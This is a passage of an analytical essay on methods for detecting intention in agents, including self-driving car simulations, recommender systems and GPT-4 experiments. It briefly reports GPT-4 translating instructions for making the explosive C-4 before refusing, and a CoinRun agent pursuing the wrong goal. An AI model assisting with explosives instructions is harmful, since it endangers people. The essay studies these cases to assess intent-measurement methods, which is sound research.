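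They also suggest that a modeller could give every decision a default value, such as "do nothing". That is easy for a robot that can stay where it is, but the recommender has no such option.

### Between the best and the worst policy

Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a different kind of comparison, which doesn't require the agent's utilities. They take an event, such as a collision, and calculate its probability *P* under the agent's policy. They also find the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy in a permitted set, Π. Two numbers then describe the agent:

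intention quotient = (*P* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

scope of agency = highest − lowest

The quotient is 1 if no permitted policy would make the event more likely, and 0 if none would make it less likely. The scope of agency measures how much the agent could influence the event. If the scope is close to zero, even a quotient of 1 is weak evidence of intent, because no other permitted policy would have changed the event's probability much.

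An incident usually lasts for several moments, so the method averages both the scope of agency and the quotient over all of them, giving more weight in the quotient's average to moments when the agent had more influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has a quotient of 0.9 when its scope of agency is 0.8. It then brakes at the last moment, when its scope is only 0.2, and its quotient falls to 0.1. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so braking that late does little to weaken the evidence of intent.

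Equally good policies cause no difficulty here. In the recommender example, the highest probability that a user watches is 1 and the lowest is 0. The addictive policy and the matching policy both have a quotient of 1, and neither affects the other's score. Adding a policy to Π changes the result only if the event's probability under that policy falls outside the previous range.

The disadvantage is that the quotient can't distinguish an aim from a side effect. If Bob's fire was certain to destroy Alice's car, which would otherwise have been safe, his quotient and scope of agency for destroying the car are both 1, the same as for collecting the insurance. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only to measure *evidence* of intentional behaviour, but in Bob's case that evidence would be misleading.

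The method also ignores what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80 km/h. The car speeds up wherever it should slow down, so the method finds evidence that it is speeding intentionally, although it is trying to obey the limit. The thesis defends the method on the grounds that other road users face the same danger whether the car speeds by mistake or on purpose. That is a good reason to hold the manufacturer responsible, but it doesn't show that the car intended to speed.

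### A collision at a crosswalk

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their method on a simulated street. A car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk after a parked truck has blocked its view and a slippery surface has made braking less effective. At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast, at speeds of up to 5 metres per second. (Their formula counts a collision when the two are within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it, which would include a car at the far end of the street. Presumably they meant "and".)

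If the scope of agency was at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intention, and a quotient of 0.25 or less counted as evidence against it. The thesis calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, since a criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than a civil claim.

In the original sequence of events, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope of agency only 0.18. The car behaved almost as if it were trying to collide, but on that road it could do little to avoid a collision. The researchers therefore added variations of the events, five at a time, changing where the road was slippery and by how much, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there.

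| Sequences analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the original) | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

After 21 sequences, both numbers had reached their thresholds, and the method found evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally.

These variations differ in kind from the alternatives in a reference set. As the thesis explains, the quotient concerns what the agent could have done differently, while the variations concern what it would have done in different situations. Most of the evidence against this car comes from roads where it had more control than on the day of the collision. A court might accept that as evidence of how the car generally behaves, but it is less direct evidence of why this collision happened.

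The researchers then compared three cars. The first, the same car as before, ended with a quotient of 0.86 after 21 sequences. The second reached the limit of 100 sequences with a quotient of 0.53, so the result was inconclusive. The third ended with 0.14 after 26 sequences, which was evidence that it didn't intend to hit anyone.

According to the thesis, Cano Córdoba and his colleagues programmed the first car to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second to ignore the pedestrian's position, and the third to drive cautiously. The scores put the cars in the right order, and a reckless driver does seem to belong in the middle. But the researchers designed the cars and the collision to illustrate the method, so the result shows only that the method can work on a simple case. The thesis describes a proper validation as one that compares the scores with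 people's judgments, and leaves that experiment for others.

### Should a parked car count?

The set Π in this study left out every policy that would stop the car when no pedestrian was within 15 metres. Cano Córdoba and colleagues explain that they wanted to avoid an unfair comparison with these unrealistic policies.

This can make a difference, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose the car's policy gives a 0.6 chance of a collision, and the permitted policies give chances from 0.4 to 0.8. The table shows what happens if we also admit a policy of staying parked, which never causes a collision, or one of pursuing the pedestrian, which always does.

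| Policy added | Lowest | Highest | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Parked car | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Pursuing car | 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without the parked car among the alternatives, there isn't enough evidence to draw a conclusion. Adding it raises the quotient to 0.75 and the scope of agency to 0.8, and both pass the researchers' thresholds. The car being tested behaves the same way in both cases, but comparing it with a parked car makes it look as if it was trying to hit someone.

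Doing nothing can therefore be an unfair comparison. Cars are for taking people places, and every car on the road is more dangerous than one in a garage. The distortion is worst when even the safest moving car would be dangerous, as on a slippery road with a blocked view. If the lowest probability among moving cars were 0.01 instead of 0.4, including the parked car would raise the quotient only from about 0.747 to 0.75.

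The table also shows why an accuser would want to include the parked car, which raises the quotient by lowering the minimum, and why a defender would want to include the pursuing car, which lowers the quotient by raising the maximum. The published rule excludes some unrealistically safe policies but no unrealistically dangerous ones, so it tends to favour the accused car. This seems a reasonable precaution, although the researchers don't report how their results would change under a different rule.

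Their rule is also too narrow. They say they want to exclude cars that move unreasonably slowly, but it excludes only cars that stop. A car that crawled along the empty street at 1 metre per second would still be in Π, and its chance of a collision might be almost as low as a parked car's.

If every way of driving down a street carries a 40% risk of hitting someone, the driver should stop and wait, even if the nearest pedestrian is 20 metres away. Leaving stopping out of the comparison could hide a serious failure. But that failure would be recklessness, and we can blame someone for not stopping without concluding that they wanted a collision.

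The thesis proves that the quotient for *avoiding* an event is always 1 minus the quotient for reaching it, and that the scope of agency is the same for both. The cautious car's quotient is 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian, so it is 0.86 for avoiding a hit. In the example above, including the parked car lowers the quotient for avoiding a collision from 0.5 to 0.25, so a driver who was making a moderate effort to be safe then seems to be making hardly any.

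### Other baselines and other choosers

We can also compare the agent's policy with a random one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how much better we can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. If we knew only that the recommender's goal was to get users to watch, we would give a probability of 1/2 to each of the two kinds of content that work for each user. Under a random policy, each of the three kinds has a probability of 1/3. The score for the addictive policy is therefore log(1/2) − log(1/3), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms.

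The matching policy gets the same score, so the tie doesn't affect this method either. Comparing with a random policy also avoids having to decide what is normal or what counts as doing nothing. But the score depends on how we list the options. If the algorithm could choose among ten kinds of content and still only two worked for each user, the score would rise to log(1/2) − log(1/10), or about 1.61. The method also doesn't identify which effects gave the agent a reason to act, because it only measures how well a goal explains behaviour overall.

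Definition 6 refers to policies that the agent could have followed instead, which raises the question of who chooses the policy. Many learning systems are *model-free*, meaning they learn by trial and error what to do in each situation, without a model for predicting the results. After training, such a system does what it has learned without comparing its policy with any other.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent might still have intentions in a legal sense. It uses the legal philosopher Duff's definition, under which people intend a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't explicitly require planning. A system that gets rewards for a result could be said to want it, and its training has led it to choose actions that make the result more likely. The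 paper concedes that calling this a belief may be too loose a use of the word.

Even if we accept this argument, we still need to decide what belongs in REF(π). An earlier requirement was that the agent could have performed each alternative and knew it could, but a model-free system may not represent any alternatives. The most natural substitutes are policies that the same training could have produced. Under that rule, matching tastes would count as an alternative for the recommender if training could have led to it, even if the finished algorithm can't consider it.

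*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to an algorithm's design, which its developers choose. An outcome is then intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. The alternatives are other designs, which are easier to identify because developers often discuss and record the designs they reject. But the intention we find may belong to the developers rather than the system. For example, a company could design a recommender only to increase viewing time, and training could still produce a policy of showing addictive content that nobody at the company had considered.

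When there are several agents, the best and worst policies for one can depend on what the others do. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat the other agents as part of the environment, with fixed probabilities for what they will do. Suppose two cars approach a junction and will collide only if neither gives way. The first car has a scope of agency of 1 if the second never gives way, but 0 if the second always does. In the latter case, we can't infer whether the first car intended a collision from its willingness to drive straight on.

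*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies responsibility, rather than intention, in cases like this. It examines how the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently, and how agents should behave if they know that others will hold them responsible. A car might then accept a longer journey to avoid a penalty for a collision. So how we assign responsibility may affect the second car's policy, and also the alternatives that were really open to the first car.

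## Can intention be tested without choosing alternatives?

We could test whether an agent intended an effect by guaranteeing the effect and watching whether the agent behaves differently, without listing what else the agent could have done. If Bob left his garage intact when he heard that the insurer would pay anyway, an observer could conclude that he had intended to get the money. The observer would not need to know how much Bob valued the money or what other options he had.

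### Watching for a change of behaviour

Ward and colleagues use this idea to define *behavioural* intention (Definition 13). They treat an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every version of its environment, including versions in which certain outcomes are guaranteed. The agent intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to a minimal selection of outcomes and situations that, when guaranteed, makes the agent change its policy. This definition doesn't include a reference set, unlike their utility-based test in Definition 6.

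Their Theorem 14, mentioned earlier, proves that the two definitions agree if the agent always follows a best policy and chooses one policy over another only when the first is strictly better.

For the proof, suppose the agent follows policy π but switches to another policy, π̂, once we guarantee some of the outcomes of π. The guarantee doesn't change the value of π, which produced those outcomes anyway. An agent that always chooses the best policy therefore switches only if π̂ has become at least as good, which is what Definition 6 requires. Conversely, suppose the guarantee makes π̂ at least as good as π. If π̂ is now better, the agent has to switch. If the two are equal, it might stay with π, so the proof needs the second condition, which is that the agent departs from π̂, the "baseline policy", only to gain utility.

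So the proof uses alternatives in two places. The first half works only if π̂ is in the reference set for π. Since the agent may switch to any policy open to it, we can be sure the theorem holds in general only if the reference set contains all of them. The second half relies on a default policy that the agent falls back on when it has nothing to gain. For Daniel, that would naturally be doing nothing. The agent needs a default because the second condition would exclude ties if it applied to every pair of policies, and guaranteeing an effect can create ties. For example, once we guarantee that every user will watch, all nine of the recommender's policies are worth 1.

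Daniel's utilities imply that he would switch to program 2 if we guaranteed the schools but stay with program 1 if we guaranteed the clinics, so the clinics again look unintended. The test doesn't specify a reference set, but Daniel chooses from everything he could do, so the result is the same as if the set contained every alternative.

If we withdrew program 2 and repeated the experiment, Daniel would count as intending both. But someone has to decide which options to withdraw, and that means choosing a reference set.

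The behavioural test copes better with ties. Suppose Daniel's only alternatives are to pay for program 1 through a second, equally good bank or to do nothing. If the second bank is in the reference set, Definition 4.4 implies that he intends nothing. In the experiment, he keeps using the first bank until we guarantee both the schools and the clinics. He then does nothing, so the test detects both intentions. This works only if he breaks ties the same way every time. If he tossed a coin to choose a bank, he would sometimes change banks after we guaranteed an effect he didn't care about.

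Satisficing is still a problem. If Daniel takes program 2 because it is the first on his list that is good enough, he takes it whichever of its effects we guarantee, so by this test he intended none of them.

### Bananas, explosives and coins

The behavioural test is attractive for language models because nobody could list every reply a model might have written. In an early demonstration, Ward and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It agreed when the user suggested a banana in the question, but kept hinting at a banana when the user suggested an apple instead. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

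The researchers had given GPT-4 its goal, so they already knew the right answer. The test can mislead when the goal is unknown, as another of their demonstrations shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

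Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm. On either explanation, the extra sentence guaranteed an effect but also gave GPT-4 information that was relevant for other reasons. The same problem could arise with people. If someone told Daniel that the clinics were already paid for, he might wonder who had paid and whether the area needed more clinics.

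Researchers can avoid choosing alternative actions by changing the environment directly. In the video game CoinRun, a player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed the coin in front of the agent instead, the agent still ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues infer that getting the coin wasn't enough, on its own, to explain the agent's behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route when the coin was moved.

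### Looking for means and adjusting to setbacks

The philosopher Michael Bratman identifies an intention by its role in planning. People who intend an effect look for ways to bring it about, reject other plans that would prevent it, and adjust what they do if it is at risk. A terror bomber finds out where civilians live and changes course if they move, but a tactical bomber does neither.

This seems to give the right answer about Daniel. Suppose he has chosen program 1 and a landowner refuses to sell the site for one of the clinics. If Daniel starts looking for another site, he intends to support clinics, however many rival programs he turned down. The test requires evidence of how he plans, such as his letters or his reaction to a setback, but not knowledge of his utilities. Some AI systems provide similar evidence. In another version of the banana game, the user would say "banana" only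 after saying "monkey", and GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first. Such reasoning is useful evidence if it reflects how the system chose its reply.

The difficulty is connecting an intention with a particular action. The woman who made tea would put out a fire in her kitchen, so she has a lasting intention to keep her house standing, but that isn't why she makes tea. Likewise, the man who saved George would walk round a puddle on the way to the lake to keep his shoes clean. He would do this even if nobody else were in danger, and in that case it would be wrong to say that he saved George partly to keep his shoes clean.

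The man's intention to keep his shoes clean helps explain this rescue because it led him to reject another one. Bratman's account can capture this, since people who intend to keep their shoes clean reject plans that would ruin them. But applying it requires knowing that the man considered saving Tom and Jim. So the planning test still needs alternatives, and it takes them from the agent's own deliberation. This works well when the agent has deliberated, but it doesn't help with a system that has learned what to do by trial and error and never considers other options.

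### Would the action have failed?

The legal philosopher Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, proposes a "test of failure". We ask whether the agent would regard the action as a failure if the effect didn't occur. Mrs Hyam poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and lit it, to frighten her into leaving town. Her plan would have failed if the house hadn't caught fire or Mrs Booth hadn't been frightened, but not if everyone had escaped unhurt. Duff concludes that she didn't act with the intention of causing death or injury, although she foresaw it as likely.

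The test can even classify a welcome effect as a side effect. A teacher fails an essay that deserves to fail. He knows the grade will hurt the student, who has annoyed him all term, and he is glad that it will. If the student turned out not to care, the teacher would still think he had done his job.

One objection is that the test seems to miss effects that an agent intends only as means. Suppose a man writes a begging letter in which he pretends to be a poor widow. The recipient sees through it but sends him money anyway. Because he got the money, it may seem that his failure to deceive her didn't matter. Duff replies that the test must use the agent's beliefs when he acted. The man thought he would get the money only by deceiving her, so he intended to deceive her.

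Suppose the 5 schools open but nobody ever builds the clinics. Program 1 is then worth 4 to Daniel, which is better than doing nothing (0) but worse than program 2 would have been (6). Whether program 1 failed depends on which of these he compares it with. Duff could say that it succeeded as a way of supporting schools and failed as a way of supporting clinics, just as he says that Mrs Hyam could have succeeded in setting fire to the house and failed to frighten anyone. This seems right, but it assumes that supporting clinics was one of Daniel's aims. Without that assumption, we could also say that the teacher's grade had "failed" to hurt the student.

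The same difficulty arises with the shoes. Suppose the man saves George but ruins his shoes after all. The rescue is then worth −1.5 to him, and he will wish he had saved Tom and Jim. Suppose the woman's kettle sets fire to her house. The fire harms her far more than the tea benefits her, but she would call this a disaster, not a failed attempt to make tea. The man might say the same about his shoes. We can't tell from their utilities which description is right, because both outcomes are worse than doing nothing. The test relies on the agent's own standard of success, which a defendant has an obvious reason to misreport.

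Duff's underlying account of acting for a reason reintroduces alternatives more directly. On this account, people act *because* they want a result only if they meet two conditions. They wouldn't act this way unless they wanted the result and believed the action might produce it. And they would choose a different action if they believed it would achieve the result much more efficiently.

If Daniel didn't care about clinics, program 1 would be worth 4 to him, program 2 would be worth 1 and doing nothing would be worth 0. He would still choose program 1, so by the first condition the clinics are not one of his reasons. Duff discusses a simpler case of this kind, in which someone returns a lost wallet for the reward but would have returned it without one. He says we can solve the problem by describing this person more fully, as wanting to get the reward *or* to return lost property.

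A similar description fits Daniel if his only alternative is to do nothing, since either the schools or the clinics alone would be enough reason for him to support program 1. It no longer fits when program 2 is available, because if he cared only about clinics, program 2 would be worth 4 and program 1 would be worth 3, so he would switch. So even the fuller description of his reasons depends on which alternatives he had.

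### Taking an effect away

Causal accounts of intention are meant to identify an agent's purposes by experiment. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (Compagno, 2024) uses sport as an example. Practising a sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which helps them live longer. It also wins them medals. All these effects occur together, so we can't tell from observation which ones people want.

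Compagno lists three ways we could be wrong in guessing that people practise in order to be fit. They may want a *further* effect of fitness, such as a longer life. They may want a *mediating* effect that leads to fitness, such as losing weight. Or they may want a *parallel* effect, such as winning medals.

We can test whether people intend an effect by interfering with it and seeing whether they carry on. If we ban some athletes from competitions and they practise as much as before, this is evidence that they weren't practising for the medals. We can't test weight loss the same way, because preventing it would also prevent fitness. Compagno suggests imposing a diet without protein, which would prevent fitness but still allow weight loss. If people still practise, fitness wasn't the purpose.

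This method requires a correct causal model and a way to interfere with one effect at a time, but it doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. However, it can miss one purpose when another is enough to motivate the action. Someone who trains for both fitness and medals may keep training without the medals. Similarly, Daniel would still choose program 1 under a general ban on clinics, so the clinics would look unintended.

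In a companion paper, *A Counterfactual View of Intention* (2024), Compagno also considers cases where the effect is guaranteed whether or not the agent acts. If people light fires for heat, we would expect them not to light one in a room that is already warm. The paper draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who says that we can contradict an intention by telling the agent either that the effect won't happen even if she acts, or that it will happen whether she acts or not.

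These two objections can lead to different verdicts. If someone tells Daniel that the clinics will exist anyway, he stays with program 1. But suppose they tell him that program 1 won't produce any clinics, while program 2 still will. The table gives the values in this case and in three similar ones. In each row, the performed action loses one effect and the alternatives stay the same.

| Action without one of its effects | Its value now | Doing nothing | Other alternative |
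|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 without the clinics | 4 | 0 | 6 (program 2) |
| Program 1 without the schools | 3 | 0 | 6 (program 2) |
| Saving George without clean shoes | −1.5 | 0 | 8.5 (saving Tom and Jim) |
| Making tea without an intact house | −99 | 0 | −100 (arson) |

In every row, the agent would now do something else. If we use this as a test of intention, Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics, and the man intends to spare his shoes. But by the same test, the woman makes tea in order to keep her house standing. She wouldn't make tea if doing so burned the house down, but this shows only that she has a reason not to burn it down.

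The verdict on Daniel also depends on program 2. If his only alternative were to do nothing, he would stay with program 1 whether it lost its clinics or its schools, so neither would count as intended on its own. Including program 2 lets us detect his interest in clinics when we remove the effect from program 1, but prevents us from detecting it when we guarantee the effect.

### Intentional interventions

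Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, build inaction into the model by using two copies of a causal model with the same background conditions. One copy represents what would have happened if the agent had not intervened, and the other represents what did happen. The agent sets a variable *X* by a rule *X* = *f*(*y*), where *y* is the value that the goal variable *Y* would have had without any intervention. For example, someone who turns on the heating when the room would otherwise be cold follows such a rule.

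The rule *f* doesn't have to be the best one for the agent, so the method doesn't assume that agents maximise utility. If someone smoked in order to damage their lungs, we could in principle find out by changing one effect at a time and seeing whether they still smoked. A smoker who wants only the pleasure would stop if cigarettes no longer gave any, but would carry on if they no longer left tar in the lungs.

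The method can also help detect whether someone has intervened. Suppose that in a causal model, the weather and the heater both affect a room's temperature but not each other. If the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad, either the model is missing a causal link or someone has been turning the heater on. But a thermostat would produce the same pattern. In the companion paper, Compagno accepts that such models can't establish whether something is an action, so researchers have to decide this separately.

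Compagno and Zennaro also assume that the agent knows the true causal structure and that the background conditions stay roughly the same while the agent acts. Their method therefore doesn't apply to Louis, who ran over a pedestrian without knowing it was his uncle.

The old problem returns if we apply the experiment to Daniel. His rule chooses among all the programs open to him, so only the schools appear to be his goal. If we withdraw program 2, he changes his choice only when we guarantee both effects, but the basic definition allows just one goal variable. Compagno and Zennaro leave multiple goals to later work. They suggest that researchers could test every combination of effects, but acknowledge that this becomes impractical as the number grows.

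Treating inaction as the starting point also makes omissions hard to detect. Compagno and Zennaro note that when an agent sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway, the intervention cannot be detected from the data. This applies to the man who let Tom and Jim drown, because the world in which he stood on the shore is the same as the world without his intervention. To discover that he was concerned for his shoes, someone would have had to lend him boots and see whether he went in. That experiment compares standing still with a rescue, as the formal test does when the reference set includes the rescue.
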